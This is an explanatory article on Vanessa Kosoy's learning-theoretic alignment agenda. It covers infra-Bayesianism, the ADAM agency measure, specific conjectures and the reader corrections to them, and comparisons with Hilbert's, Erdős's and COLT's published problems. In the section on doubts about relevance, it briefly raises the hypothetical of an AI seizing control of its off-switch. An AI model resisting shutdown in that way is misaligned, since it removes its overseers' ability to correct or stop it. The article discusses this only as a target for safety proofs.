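# Vanessa Kosoy's practice of publishing open conjectures in AI alignment theory

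## What does Kosoy publish, and why does she publish it unsolved?

Vanessa Kosoy is a researcher in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. She leads the learning-theoretic agenda, a programme dating from 2018 to build a mathematical theory of intelligent agents. Besides theorems, she publishes a good deal of unfinished mathematics. It consists of research directions, which are areas she thinks someone should explore; open problems, which are specific questions whose answers she does not predict; and conjectures, which are specific claims she believes but has not proved. Most of this work appears on LessWrong, a blog about rationality and AI, and the connected Alignment Forum, where alignment researchers post technical work.

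Kosoy told the interviewer Will Petillo that she took a bachelor's degree in mathematics and then worked for many years in software, mostly in computer vision. She began alignment research in her free time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, later funded some of it, and the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker, enabled her to do it full time.

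The agenda's goal is a theory in which researchers can prove that a particular AI design is aligned. Where a proof is out of reach, Kosoy would accept a rigorous conjecture with strong support. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), her status report on the programme, compares this to cryptography, where much of the field rests on such conjectures. A proof of alignment would hold only under stated assumptions about the world and the machine, but people could then focus their doubts on those assumptions instead of on a long chain of informal steps. Kosoy notes that a provably secure protocol does not protect a user whose password is a birthday, so people would still have to check that the assumptions hold in the real system.

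### The basic concepts

The agenda starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI treats every computer program as a possible description of its surroundings, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. Suppose a lamp has alternated daily between red and green for ten days, ending on green, and AIXI earns a point for guessing the next colour. Every program that prints those ten colours is still a candidate, and a program of ℓ bits has a weight of roughly 2^−ℓ. "Alternate for ever" is shorter than "alternate for ten days, then stay green", so it gets more weight and AIXI guesses red. No computer can run AIXI, because some programs never halt and no general method can identify them all. Kosoy uses AIXI as a reference point and asks what a realistic theory would have to change.

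A realistic learner considers fewer possibilities. Its hypothesis class is the set of descriptions of the world that it searches for the true one. For example, a gambler might know that one of two slot machines pays a dollar on 80% of plays and the other on 20%, but not which is which. The gambler's hypothesis class then has two members, "left is better" and "right is better".

Regret is the reward the learner loses, over a given number of rounds, compared with a reference strategy that knows the true hypothesis. If the gambler tries each machine ten times, the ten plays on the worse machine cost 10 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 6 dollars on average. With a good learning method, regret per play shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer, whichever hypothesis is true.

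Some hypothesis classes allow no such method. David Matolcsi, who studied Kosoy's theory for three and a half months on a research fellowship, gives the standard example in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023). Under one hypothesis, the agent's first move sends it to a permanent heaven or a permanent hell, and under the other, the destinations are swapped, so no first move is safe under both. Such an irreversible mistake is called a trap, and Matolcsi writes that neither classical learning theory nor Kosoy's extension has a good account of how to act when there may be traps.

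A different difficulty arises when the class doesn't contain the truth, which learning theorists call a nonrealizable problem. Kosoy writes in the abstract of a talk at the University of Sydney that almost every real-world phenomenon is nonrealizable, except for toy problems. An agent cannot hold a complete model of a larger world that contains it. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, adds that the no-free-lunch theorems of learning theory rule out treating every environment as possible.

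Matolcsi gives an example of how badly this can go. An agent's class contains only worlds in which each observation is an independent random draw. Its rule is to play the worse of two actions as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and to switch permanently to the better action when the pattern first breaks. If the observations are fair coin flips, the pattern breaks almost at once, and the agent makes two bad plays on average. So the rule has low regret in the worlds the agent considers. But in a world where the observations always alternate, the agent plays the worse action forever.

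Kosoy's answer, developed with Alex Appel, is infra-Bayesianism. The podcast AXRP (2021) introduced it as a modification of Bayesian decision theory for agents whose true environment may not be among those they can consider. Each hypothesis becomes a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions ("convex" means that any mixture of two members is also a member). In AXRP's episode 14, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy illustrates the idea with a string of bits in which the agent can predict only every other bit. If the agent knows, for example, that the even-numbered bits are all 0, its credal set contains every distribution with that property, so the true environment is in the set however complicated the odd-numbered bits are.

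To act, the agent looks at the worst case. For a credal set C and a reward U it chooses the policy π that attains

max over π of ( min over P in C of E[U] ),

where the expectation depends on both π and P. Suppose one slot machine pays on somewhere between 30% and 90% of plays and another on between 40% and 50%. The agent picks the second machine, because it guarantees 40 cents a play and the first guarantees only 30. A Bayesian who spread belief evenly over both ranges would pick the first, at 60 cents against 45. The worst-case agent gives up some expected reward in exchange for a guarantee that holds across the whole set.

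### Where the problems appear

Kosoy set out the programme in 2018 in "The Learning-Theoretic AI Alignment Research Agenda". It won the $7,500 first prize among 12 entrants in the third round of the AI Alignment Prize. The organisers, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018), most liked that it explained "in concrete enough ways to encourage productive debate and disagreement" why she works on her chosen problems.

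The 2018 post offers mostly research directions. One is the question of what assumption about the world would explain why intelligent beings so rarely fall into traps. Kosoy pointed out that billions of years of evolution never produced a gene sequence that destroyed all life, and suggested that great destruction may be hard to cause. A commenter objected that people had dealt with ozone-destroying chemicals and the threat of nuclear war by thinking, and that a generally favourable environment explained little. Kosoy replied that her assumption might be oversimplified but the question remained, and she sketched other ways to formalize it in the same thread.

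In October 2019 Kosoy started a shortform, a running thread of brief notes. It suits statements too small or unfinished for an article, such as a definition, the outline of an argument, or a single conjecture.

"Infra-Bayesian physicalism", which LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* index dates to 30 November 2021, is much more technical, with two further posts for the proofs. It deals with a flaw in AIXI that Kosoy calls Cartesian privilege. AIXI looks for the simplest program that reproduces its own observations, whereas physicists look for simple laws governing particles and fields. Those laws become very complicated when rewritten to describe the colours falling on one person's retina. The problems here arise inside a formal theory that a reader has to learn first. A notorious one is the monotonicity principle. In the original theory, an agent cannot assign negative value to a computation,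 so it cannot count suffering as worse than nothing.

The status report followed on 19 April 2023. It names five key problems: the limits on an agent's computing power, the lack of performance guarantees for any particular world, how to define goals about things the agent never observes directly, Cartesian privilege, and the question of which physical systems count as agents. Kosoy then lists 18 numbered research directions, many with subdivisions. They vary greatly in how precisely they are stated. Direction 2 is the whole theory of deep learning. Direction 7 contains a yes-or-no question about the computational difficulty of optimal planning, and Direction 14 contains a conjecture about cooperation in repeated games, with question marks still in its hypotheses.

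### Her reasons

Kosoy's most direct argument for publishing her open problems is a reply to Nate Soares of MIRI. As she reports his view, alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that adding more people to the same programme does not help much. She thinks her agenda is an exception, with "a variety of shovel-ready problems that can be attacked in parallel", and she gives this as a reason for writing the 2023 report. Another reason was that the organisation ALTER had announced a prize for work on the agenda.

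The list of directions partly supports her claim. A person can work on planning with irreversible actions without waiting for a result about games between agents. But Kosoy also writes that the directions have many connections, and that if several succeed, someone will have to merge them into a unified theory. That work may be harder to divide among people working independently.

She also thinks the theory lacks people more than anything else. She told Petillo that experiments need theorists to interpret them and that "we just need more theorists". In the status report, she judges progress good for the hours spent, says most of the work lies ahead, and plans to bring in more researchers. She also wanted a written reference to save time, because most of the agenda's written output was technical and she kept having to explain its purpose in private conversations. Similarly, she advises making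 theorem statements self-contained so that people who skim can follow them.

Publishing a question early can also reveal that somebody has already answered it. In Direction 9, Kosoy proposed a new kind of decision process, and she acknowledged in a later edit that it already existed in the literature under another name. In an edit to Direction 11, she credits Foster and colleagues with significant progress that she had not known about when she first wrote it.

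Kosoy is more cautious about openness in deep learning theory, because breakthroughs there might make AI more capable as well as better understood. She therefore gives that direction lower priority and wants anyone who pursues it to have the judgement to "self-censor if necessary".

### The cost of entry

Other people can work on Kosoy's open problems only if they understand them, and her work can be hard to follow even for a sympathetic reader. LessWrong's index includes two long critiques by sympathetic outsiders, Steven Byrnes's "My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety" (2021) and David Matolcsi's "A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism" (2023). Byrnes calls her a deep fountain of knowledge but says he had trouble understanding parts of her position, which he attributes partly to pedagogy and partly to different assumptions.

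Matolcsi, who has a background in pure mathematics, is blunter. After his months of study, he still did not claim to understand infra-Bayesianism in detail, and Kosoy had told him that only three people in the world fully understood the original series of posts. He found even the simplest toy calculation in the physicalist theory a huge struggle. He had expected many results behind the formulas but found mainly definitions, theory-building and some conjectures. He thought this unsurprising, since the problems were hard and basically two people had worked on them for a few years. Still, he advised newcomers to pick a problem and try their own approach before reading hers.

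Kosoy and her collaborators have conceded part of this. A note at the top of *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) now warns that the series uses obsolete notation and recommends Brittany Gelb's newer posts as an introduction. LessWrong's index also lists many efforts to explain the theory: exercises and a video series in 2022, a $500 bounty in 2023 for an account in the language of game theory, Kosoy's video lectures in 2024, and an online course and Gelb's posts in 2025. So many introductions suggest that the theory is hard to learn, though it is attracting people willing to explain it.

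The objection applies less to the agenda as a whole. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* Kosoy complains that readers often mistake infra-Bayesianism for the entire programme, and she describes Directions 9 to 11 as fitting perfectly within classical reinforcement learning theory. A graduate student in that field could start on them without learning about credal sets. Matolcsi's months of work also produced new mathematics, since his *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* includes his own examples of what infra-Bayesian learners fail to do.

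### Doubts about relevance

Matolcsi suspects that someone could learn the necessary background, solve a problem, and still contribute nothing to AI safety. He accepts that capable agents may approximate some mathematical ideal but doubts that the first dangerous ones will come close enough for the ideal to be informative. He writes that Napoleon had goals and sometimes changed his mind on evidence, but that a theory of the difference between Bayesian and infra-Bayesian reasoning would not have helped Napoleon's schoolteacher raise a peaceful citizen. He expects powerful AI to be a similar tangle of heuristics.

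Byrnes has a more technical worry. In Kosoy's approach, a proof that an AI has low regret on a well-chosen objective would show, for example, that it does not seize control of its off-switch, because doing so would score badly. Byrnes thinks this is too easy, because he believes that an AI able to invent new concepts must actively pursue goals in its own thinking, and that nobody will prove a regret bound for such a system without first dealing with the possibility that those goals are wrong.

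Kosoy argues that any fundamental question about intelligent agency is relevant to alignment, even if no one can trace a specific link. She reasons that if nobody understands some aspect of agency, an AI without it is probably too weak to protect humanity from other, dangerous AIs. An AI with it is probably misaligned, because alignment is a small target and designers who do not know how or why their AI has that aspect are likely to miss.

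The argument depends on what counts as fundamental. Engineers often build reliable things without understanding every part, so Kosoy must also assume that gaps in understanding matter more when building minds. Even if they do, the argument makes every basic question relevant, so a newcomer can't use it to decide which to work on first.

Kosoy also has a more specific argument against the view that intelligence is a tangle of heuristics. Evolution selected people for gathering berries and running away from lions, yet they can also write code and design rockets. To Kosoy, this hints that human intelligence rests on some general guarantee that a theorem could capture. This is only a hint, since a large enough collection of broadly useful tricks might also work for designing rockets.

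Kosoy replied to Byrnes that any reinforcement learning algorithm worth the name must have regret that vanishes in the long run, on average over some natural prior. She claimed that deep learning systems satisfy such a bound too, although nobody yet knows how to describe the prior. Her reply defends regret as a standard for judging algorithms, but it leaves open Byrnes's question of what a proof for a highly capable system would have to contain.

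She also does not assume that future AI will directly implement her theory. She described three possible uses for it to Petillo. Researchers might combine it with a future theory of deep learning, or use it to design new algorithms that they understand from the start. If neither works, they might reason by analogy from simple models. The designers of deep Q-learning, which uses neural networks, did something similar when they worked from a simpler algorithm with a mathematical theory behind it.

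Each of these takes time, and Kosoy and Matolcsi disagree about how much remains. Matolcsi expected opaque training methods to produce transformative AI before anyone devised a method they understood. Kosoy told Petillo that she thought AI capable of threatening human existence was still multiple decades away. In the status report, she is fairly optimistic that the agenda leads to a solution but finds it "much harder to say whether the solution will arrive in time".

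## What do the conjectures say, and how can a stranger test one?

How much a newcomer can do with one of the problems in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* depends on how precisely Kosoy has stated it.

### From a phrase to a formal statement

In Direction 3.3, which is a single phrase, Kosoy proposes studying "the computational complexity of learning" for robust bandits. A robust bandit is a repeated choice among options, such as slot machines, in which each hypothesis gives only a credal set of outcomes for every option. Kosoy had already studied how much regret a learner incurs in this setting, but a method with low regret might still need more computing time than anyone has. People who take this up would first have to choose a family of hypotheses and decide how fast is fast enough. They could then publish a fast algorithm for that family or a proof that none exists. Either would be progress,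 but Direction 3.3 cannot be refuted, and no single result would complete it.

Direction 17.4 contains an open problem with a definite answer. It uses Kosoy's formula for how much a system behaves like an agent, the algorithmic descriptive agency measure (ADAM). To score a policy π, which is a rule for choosing actions, one looks for the goal U and the prior M that explain it best:

g(π) = max over U, M of ( min over π′ of K(π′) − K(U, M) ).

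Here K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something, and π′ ranges over all policies that achieve U at least as well as π. Suppose a chess program takes a million bits to describe and the goal of winning at chess takes a thousand. If no shorter program plays as well, the score is at least 999,000. A contrived goal such as "do exactly what this program does" doesn't raise the score, because describing it takes as many bits as describing the program.

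A policy that runs on a machine with n internal states takes roughly n log n bits to describe, since each entry in the machine's table has to name one of n states, and its score cannot be higher than that. Kosoy asks whether scores come close to this limit, and in particular whether there are infinitely many n for which some n-state policy scores at least in proportion to n. A solver could construct such policies, or show that a much shorter program always does as well.

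A commenter, Gurkenglas, tried to show the latter in an exchange preserved in *All of Gurkenglas's Comments + Replies*, by imagining a short program that goes through every machine up to some size and imitates whichever one does best. The program would need only the goal, the prior and the size limit. Since even an enormous limit can have a very short description, scores would barely grow with n. Gurkenglas noticed one obstacle, which is that a program can compute Kosoy's utilities to any accuracy but can't always compare them, because two that agree to a billion digits might still differ later. The suggested remedy was to require comparable utilities.

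Kosoy replied that the program could not measure performance in any case, because the prior covers every program, including those that never halt. Extra information would allow an approximation, but it would also make the program longer. She added that comparable utilities could depend on only finitely many time steps, which would rule out even the usual discounting of future rewards. Gurkenglas conceded having overlooked the point about measuring performance, and the problem remained open.

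Another commenter questioned the measure because Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, and a program that explicitly searches for the best action can be very short. In the chess example, a short program that examines every possible continuation would play perfectly given unlimited time, so the million-bit program would lose its high score for winning. Kosoy agreed that this was important. She said she expected the present version to be only a toy model and a more realistic one to count computing time. A solution to 17.4 would therefore apply to a definition that Kosoy intends to replace.

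In Direction 17.2, Kosoy conjectures that if a program uses coin flips to generate policies, the policies' average score is at most about the complexity of the program. Coin flips easily produce complicated policies, but she expects most of them to be aimless. A short program of this kind whose policies were highly agentic on average would refute the conjecture. Kosoy has not marked it as proved or false.

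Kosoy's Physicalist Agreement Conjecture, which she labels informal, is that two agents' beliefs will become similar if they reason by infra-Bayesian physicalism, live in the same universe, start with similar priors and share most of their evidence. She needs this for her alignment proposal, in which an AI works out a user's goals and pursues them, because an AI with very different beliefs from the user's could do things the user would consider catastrophic.

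To argue for the conjecture, Kosoy imagines two people, Alice and Bob, of whom Alice is much more influential. If they reason like AIXI, Alice has more reason to suspect that someone is simulating her experiences, so their beliefs diverge. If they are physicalists and Alice observes Bob closely, anyone simulating Alice's experiences must simulate Bob too, so Bob should take the possibility as seriously as she does. Kosoy considers the objection that a crude imitation of Bob might fool Alice, but does not settle it. Nobody can yet prove or refute the conjecture, because "similar" is not defined here and, as Kosoy notes, the theory has no general rule for updating beliefs. Anyone trying to solve it would first have to supply definitions.

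### Cooperation between imperfect players

The conjecture in Direction 14 is easier to experiment with. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. They play for ever, and each round counts 99% as much as the one before, so 3 points a round comes to 3 / (1 − 0.99) = 300. Allow only two strategies: always-defect, and tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move. The total payoffs are:

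| Strategy | Against tit-for-tat | Against always-defect |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 300 | 99 |
| Always-defect | 104 | 100 |

Two tit-for-tat players are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by switching strategy alone. Two defectors are also in a Nash equilibrium, since either would lose a point by switching alone. But mutual defection is not Pareto efficient. An outcome is Pareto efficient if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse, and here both players would get 300 points instead of 100 if they both played tit-for-tat.

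Kosoy replaces perfect players with players who occasionally make mistakes. In a logit equilibrium, each player picks a strategy with probability proportional to exp(λ × expected payoff), given the other player's probabilities. The number λ measures how sensitive the players are to payoffs.

With λ = 0.1, a player whose opponent is certain to use always-defect replies with tit-for-tat with probability 1 / (1 + e^0.1), or 47.5%, because a one-point loss hardly affects the choice. Mutual defection therefore can't be an equilibrium. If the opponent uses tit-for-tat with probability p, tit-for-tat scores 197p − 1 points more than always-defect. When p is 47.5%, that advantage is more than 92 points, so the player replies with tit-for-tat 99.99% of the time. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses always-defect about three times in a billion.

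With λ = 10, the players care about that single point. A nearly pure defecting equilibrium, in which they choose tit-for-tat about once in 20,000 times, remains alongside the cooperative one. With λ = 0.001, payoffs barely affect their choices, and they choose tit-for-tat only 53% of the time.

Kosoy's conjecture concerns the range between these extremes. She lets the discount factor approach 1 and λ approach zero, with λ shrinking more slowly than the gap between the discount factor and 1. In the example the gap is 0.01, so λ = 0.1 is above it but still small. Players then ignore a loss in one round but respond to gains that last. She conjectures that in any repeated game, if the players use finite-state machines with enough states, every logit equilibrium approaches Pareto efficiency in this limit.

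The two-strategy example illustrates the conjecture but doesn't prove it. Kosoy's sketch allows any first move and any fixed response to the opponent's previous move, which makes eight strategies. One of them is always-cooperate, which also earns 300 against tit-for-tat, so careless players would choose it just as often. Against an equal mixture of those two, always-defect earns (104 + 500) / 2 = 302, slightly more than the 300 that each of them earns. If there were a few defectors, tit-for-tat would do better than always-cooperate, because it earns 99 against a defector and always-cooperate earns nothing. Kosoy's conclusion may well hold, but it needs a longer argument than the example suggests.

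A programmer could search for a counterexample by listing all the machines up to some size, computing their payoffs against one another, and following the equilibria as the discount factor rises. An inefficient equilibrium that persisted would be a good candidate, though someone would still have to prove that it persists in the limit. A refutation might also be partial. Kosoy left open whether the conjecture extends to stochastic games, in which the situation changes from round to round, and whether the number of states needs a fixed bound. She has posted neither a proof nor a correction. In a later review of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she called Hanna Gabor's newer approach, infra-Bayesian haggling, the most promising direction for systems of several agents.

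### The conjecture that a reader's question refuted

Direction 17.5 is about whether an observer who knows what an agent would do in every situation can work out what it wants. Kosoy cites an argument by Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour alone isn't enough, because any policy is optimal for the goal of following that policy. ADAM excludes such contrived goals, but several natural goals might still fit the same behaviour.

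Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every utility, or adding 5 to each, changes no decision. Kosoy conjectured that for ideal agents any remaining ambiguity was, in a local sense, of this kind. Suppose that one policy is the AIXI policy for two computable utility functions, U₁ and U₂. Then, she proposed, U₁ and U₂ are locally equivalent: around every infinite history x there is a neighbourhood in which

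U₁(y) = αU₂(y) + β, with α > 0.

A neighbourhood of x contains all histories that share a long enough opening with x, and α and β may differ between neighbourhoods.

The challenge came from Frank_R, a commenter who wrote elsewhere of just starting to learn alignment theory. The exchange with Kosoy is in *All of Frank_R's Comments + Replies*. Frank_R asked, among other things, whether the conjecture should allow more than rescaling. Squaring every utility between 0 and 1, for example, leaves the best outcome the best. Kosoy said no, because squaring changes expected values. An agent prefers a guaranteed utility of 0.6 to an even chance of 0 or 1, which is worth 0.5 on average. After squaring, the guaranteed option is worth 0.36 and the gamble is still worth 0.5, so the agent prefers the gamble.

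Frank_R also asked whether one could change the utility function far from anything the optimal policy does without changing that policy. For example, if an AI playing Go valued some weird board position at −1.01 instead of −1, its winning strategy should stay the same. Frank_R had not yet checked this against the definitions, but Kosoy did and replied, "Good catch, the conjecture as stated is obviously false."

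In her counterexample, U₂ equals U₁ except after some action that the policy never takes, where U₂ is always 0. Suppose an agent chooses between two doors. Under U₁, every future behind the left door is worth between 0.5 and 1, and every future behind the right door is worth between 0 and 0.4, depending on what happens there. Under U₂, the left door's futures keep their values, but everything behind the right door is worth 0. The agent goes left in both cases, so its choice doesn't show how it ranks the futures behind the right door. But U₁ distinguishes between those futures and U₂ doesn't, so neither function is a rescaling of the other.

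Kosoy suggested four repairs. The utility function could depend only on observations, not on actions. It could come from what she calls instrumental reward functions, which reward an agent according to what its situation makes possible later. The conclusion could cover only histories that the policy produces, although she warned that this might be too weak for her alignment proposal, in which the AI pursues the user's goals more effectively than the user can. Or the conjecture could require the policy to act optimally even after actions it would never take, but she didn't see how to extend that to imperfect agents. She then edited the post to say that the conjecture as stated is false and that other versions might be true.

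Another commenter challenged the first repair with an example. An agent has two actions and two possible observations, "light" and "dark", and k is the number of lights before the first dark. The two functions are U₁ = 1 − 2^(−k) and U₂ = 1 − 3^(−k), with both equal to 1 if the lights never stop. Neither depends on actions. The commenter described a prior that gives 3/4 of its weight to a world where one of the actions always produces light, and showed that always taking that action is optimal for both functions.

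Yet the functions are not locally equivalent around the history of endless light. Both equal 1 there, so α + β = 1. For a history with n lights before the first dark, the equation for local equivalence then becomes

1 − 2^(−n) = 1 − α × 3^(−n),

which gives α = (3/2)^n. A single α would have to work for every large n, and this one keeps growing.

This example rules out the first repair as Kosoy worded it, but its agent is very simple. Her discussion concerned agents with an infinite agency score, and the commenter pointed out that this one's score is small. The commenter suspected that the same problem would arise for highly agentic policies but found it hard to construct an example. Kosoy has not replied in the comments on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. A version restricted to infinite scores is still possible, as are the other three repairs.

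Frank_R, a reader, later objected mistakenly to Kosoy's remark that every computable utility function is continuous. His counterexample was a function that depends on whether a certain symbol ever appears in an infinite history. Kosoy answered that no program can compute this function, because a program must stop after reading finitely many symbols and the symbol might appear later. Frank_R agreed and wrote out a short proof of her original statement. Both exchanges required little more than a precise definition and someone willing to test it with an example.

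### Other corrections to the 2023 post

Direction 9 concerns decision processes that Kosoy called unifilar MDPs, whose established name is regular decision processes. In these, a finite machine can compute the current state from past actions and observations, but the learner doesn't know the machine. Kosoy had asked for an algorithm whose regret depends on the number of states, the number of actions and the time needed to travel between states. In an edit, she refers readers to Ronca and De Giacomo, whose 2022 paper on learning in regular decision processes is in the *Learning-Theoretic Agenda Reading List*.

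The edit also explains why the problem is hard even when there are few states. For example, a terminal might give a reward only after the user enters a 20-bit password. A machine with a few dozen states can track the position and whether every bit so far was correct, but a learner may have to try about a million passwords. Ronca and De Giacomo avoid this problem by assuming that random actions have a good chance of reaching every state, which is false for the terminal. Kosoy considers this assumption too restrictive but a useful starting point. The remaining task in Direction 9 is to find a weaker assumption.

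The goal of Direction 11 is to find a single number, a "dimension", that determines how much experience a reinforcement learner needs. Learning theorists already have such numbers for simpler tasks, like sorting items into two classes. In an edit, Kosoy refers to Foster and colleagues, and the *Learning-Theoretic Agenda Reading List* includes a 2023 paper by Foster, Golowich and Han on the decision-estimation coefficient. Kosoy has since described this coefficient as giving a nearly universal theory of regret bounds for tasks divided into separate episodes.

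The edit on undogmatic ontologies, in Direction 16.3, answers one of Kosoy's own questions. An ontology here is the set of things used to define an agent's goals, such as how many people have malaria. It is undogmatic if it is compatible with anything the agent might observe. Kosoy wanted examples where the agent can also learn to pursue its goal and the goal cannot be restated as a reward for observations alone. She had one elaborate example and wrote that she did not know whether a finite one existed. She later added a link to a construction that produces many examples, some of them finite. She also wanted a general description of all such ontologies, which would be a further result.

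### A conjecture from the shortform

Critics can reasonably ask why infra-Bayesian agents should judge each option by its worst case. Von Neumann and Morgenstern answered the corresponding question for expected-utility theory by showing that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few plausible axioms acts as if maximizing expected utility. In her shortform, Kosoy conjectured that a similar set of axioms leads to the worst-case rule. She wrote in her later review that the conjecture, if true, "would go a long way to allaying any concerns" about whether the rule is correct.

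harfe, in *All of harfe's Comments + Replies*, found two errors in what is evidently this conjecture. One concerned the condition that a chosen credal set had to meet in order to count as the unique best choice under the worst-case rule. Suppose one option pays on 40% to 50% of plays and another on 30% to 50%. The wider range includes every possibility in the narrower one, so its worst case can never be better, whatever the agent values. It can't be the unique best choice, yet Kosoy's condition let such sets through. harfe suggested also requiring that the chosen set be minimal. Kosoy replied "You're absolutely right" and corrected the statement.

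The other error was in the ordinary Bayesian version that Kosoy gave for comparison. The available probability distributions can form a region shaped like a running track, with two straight sides and rounded ends. A point where a straight side meets a curve is an extreme point, meaning that it does not lie between two other points of the region. But expected utility increases steadily in one direction across the region, so if it is highest at that point, it is equally high all along the straight side, and no utility function makes the point the unique best choice. Kosoy weakened her claim to say that expected-utility maximizers can approximate such a choice as closely as one likes. She also suggested that a system choosing such a point comes very close to leaving part of its decision to chance, which might be grounds for excluding it.

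These corrections made the conjecture more precise, but Kosoy still listed it as unproved in her later review. harfe's objection about nested sets relied only on the fact that adding possibilities cannot improve the worst case.

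## How have mathematicians used published open problems?

Like Kosoy, David Hilbert mixed exact questions with broad areas to explore in his famous list of 23 problems, a selection of which he presented at a congress in Paris in 1900. The third problem is whether one can always cut a triangular pyramid into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into any other triangular pyramid with the same base area and height. Hilbert's student Max Dehn soon showed that this is not always possible. The sixth is to find axioms for physics, a task with no obvious end.

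Hilbert's tenth problem is the most instructive for a young theory. Hilbert wanted a procedure that would decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians in 1900 could have recognized a working procedure, but they could not have proved that none exists, because they had no exact definition of a procedure until Alonzo Church and Alan Turing supplied one in the 1930s. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof of impossibility in 1970. Kosoy's Physicalist Agreement Conjecture is in a comparable position today because it does not define what makes beliefs "similar".

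Mathematicians in Lwów, then in Poland, kept a notebook of problems at the Scottish Café from 1935 to 1941. Stefan Banach, Stanisław Mazur, Stanisław Ulam and their visitors wrote down questions, and people added answers and remarks, much as commenters reply to Kosoy's shortform. Some questions carried a prize. In 1936 Mazur offered a live goose for Problem 153, on approximating continuous functions, and Per Enflo collected it after solving the problem in 1972. Mathematicians elsewhere had little access to the notebook until Ulam circulated an English translation in the 1950s.

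Paul Erdős offered cash for solutions to his open problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, a prize might be $10 or $25, or thousands of dollars for a problem he considered important or difficult, so the amount gave others a rough guide. But Erdős scattered his problems over more than a thousand papers and many letters, so it was hard to know which were still open. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom started a website to track them. Where Erdős had been ambiguous, Bloom worked out the most sensible version of the problem. From the start of 2024 to August 2025, 111 problems on the site went from "open" to "solved", in some cases only because someone had rediscovered or verified a proof that was years old.

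### The Conference on Learning Theory

The closest model for Kosoy's practice is the open-problem session at the annual Conference on Learning Theory (COLT). The conference covers the mathematics her agenda builds on, and her paper "Ambiguous Online Learning" is in its 2026 proceedings (PMLR, *The Thirty Ninth Annual Conference on Learning Theory*). The same volume contains five open problems, three of them invited.

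COLT's *Call for Open Problems* (2026) limits submissions to four pages plus references and requires titles to begin with "Open Problem:". Each submission must state the problem clearly, explain why it matters, describe earlier work and any partial results or barriers, and be self-contained for a broad audience of theorists. The organisers ask authors to reconsider submitting if a paper solving the problem would not be "a clear accept to COLT".

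Much of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* would fail this test, which is reasonable for a survey of a whole programme. Direction 3.3 is only a phrase. Direction 17.4 contains a definite question, but a COLT audience would also want reasons to accept ADAM as a measure of agency.

A problem from 2024 shows how well the format can work. Gradient descent looks for the lowest point of a function by taking repeated steps downhill. For smooth, bowl-shaped functions, the classic guarantee is that the error after T steps shrinks in proportion to 1/T. Researchers had found that carefully chosen step lengths do better. But in *Open Problem: Anytime Convergence Rate of Gradient Descent*, Kornowski and Shamir (2024) showed that such step lengths can keep producing surprisingly large errors however long the method runs, so a user who stops at the wrong moment gets a bad answer. They asked whether any sequence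 of step lengths beats 1/T at every stopping time.

Kornowski and Shamir posted the question in June 2024, and Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2024) answered it that November in *Anytime Acceleration of Gradient Descent*. With their sequence of step sizes, the error after T steps shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T^1.119, whenever the user stops. Ignoring constant factors, the error after a million steps is about five times smaller than it would be at a rate of 1/T. The result was published at COLT in 2025, and *Lower Bounds for Anytime Acceleration of Gradient Descent* (2026) continues the same line of work. Kornowski and Shamir had needed no new definitions, and several groups already knew the techniques, but few of Kosoy's problems have either advantage.

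### Who gets the credit for a conjecture?

Mathematicians rarely object to a clearly labelled conjecture, but they disagree more about speculative work that looks finished. The best-known argument began with Jaffe and Quinn's *Theoretical mathematics* (1993), where "theoretical" means speculative. They praised Hilbert's list and other open conjectures for inspiring whole fields. They also admired the effort to classify the finite simple groups, in which Daniel Gorenstein planned the work and divided it among an informal team. Kosoy hopes for something similar from her list of directions.

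Jaffe and Quinn worried mainly about people who announce a theorem without proving it, because anyone who proved it later would be seen as filling in the details of somebody else's result and so would have little reason to try. Jaffe had experienced a version of this in 1973, when two respected mathematicians, Dobrushin and Minlos, announced a result about phase transitions in quantum field theory that he and two colleagues were trying to prove. Jaffe and his colleagues stopped work and resumed only two years later, when no proof had appeared. They eventually found two proofs, and Dobrushin and Minlos later retracted their announcement.

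Jaffe and Quinn's remedy was for authors to label unproved claims strictly, writing "conjecture" instead of "theorem" and "predict" instead of "show", and to leave a major share of the credit to whoever supplies the proof. Kosoy already labels her conjectures as conjectures, so whoever proves one can take credit for a theorem. She has also credited readers who found mistakes.

Sharing credit fairly is harder. Atiyah (1994), in *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"*, objected that Jaffe and Quinn gave too much credit to the person who proves a result. William Hodge's proof of his theorem on harmonic forms was faulty and better analysts repaired it, but mathematicians still honour Hodge for the idea. Atiyah's point is especially relevant to a theory whose definitions are still unsettled. If ADAM or a successor turned out to be the right way to measure agency, finding it might be a greater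 achievement than proving the first theorems about it.

In the same set of responses, the historian Jeremy Gray worried that labelling would let good mathematicians publish ideas "without trying flat out" to prove them, although few people were more likely to find the proofs. His concern is fair for infra-Bayesianism, because very few people understand it well. But the person who poses a conjecture isn't always the best one to find its flaws, as Frank_R's question about Direction 17.5 showed.

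### How a field loses its readers

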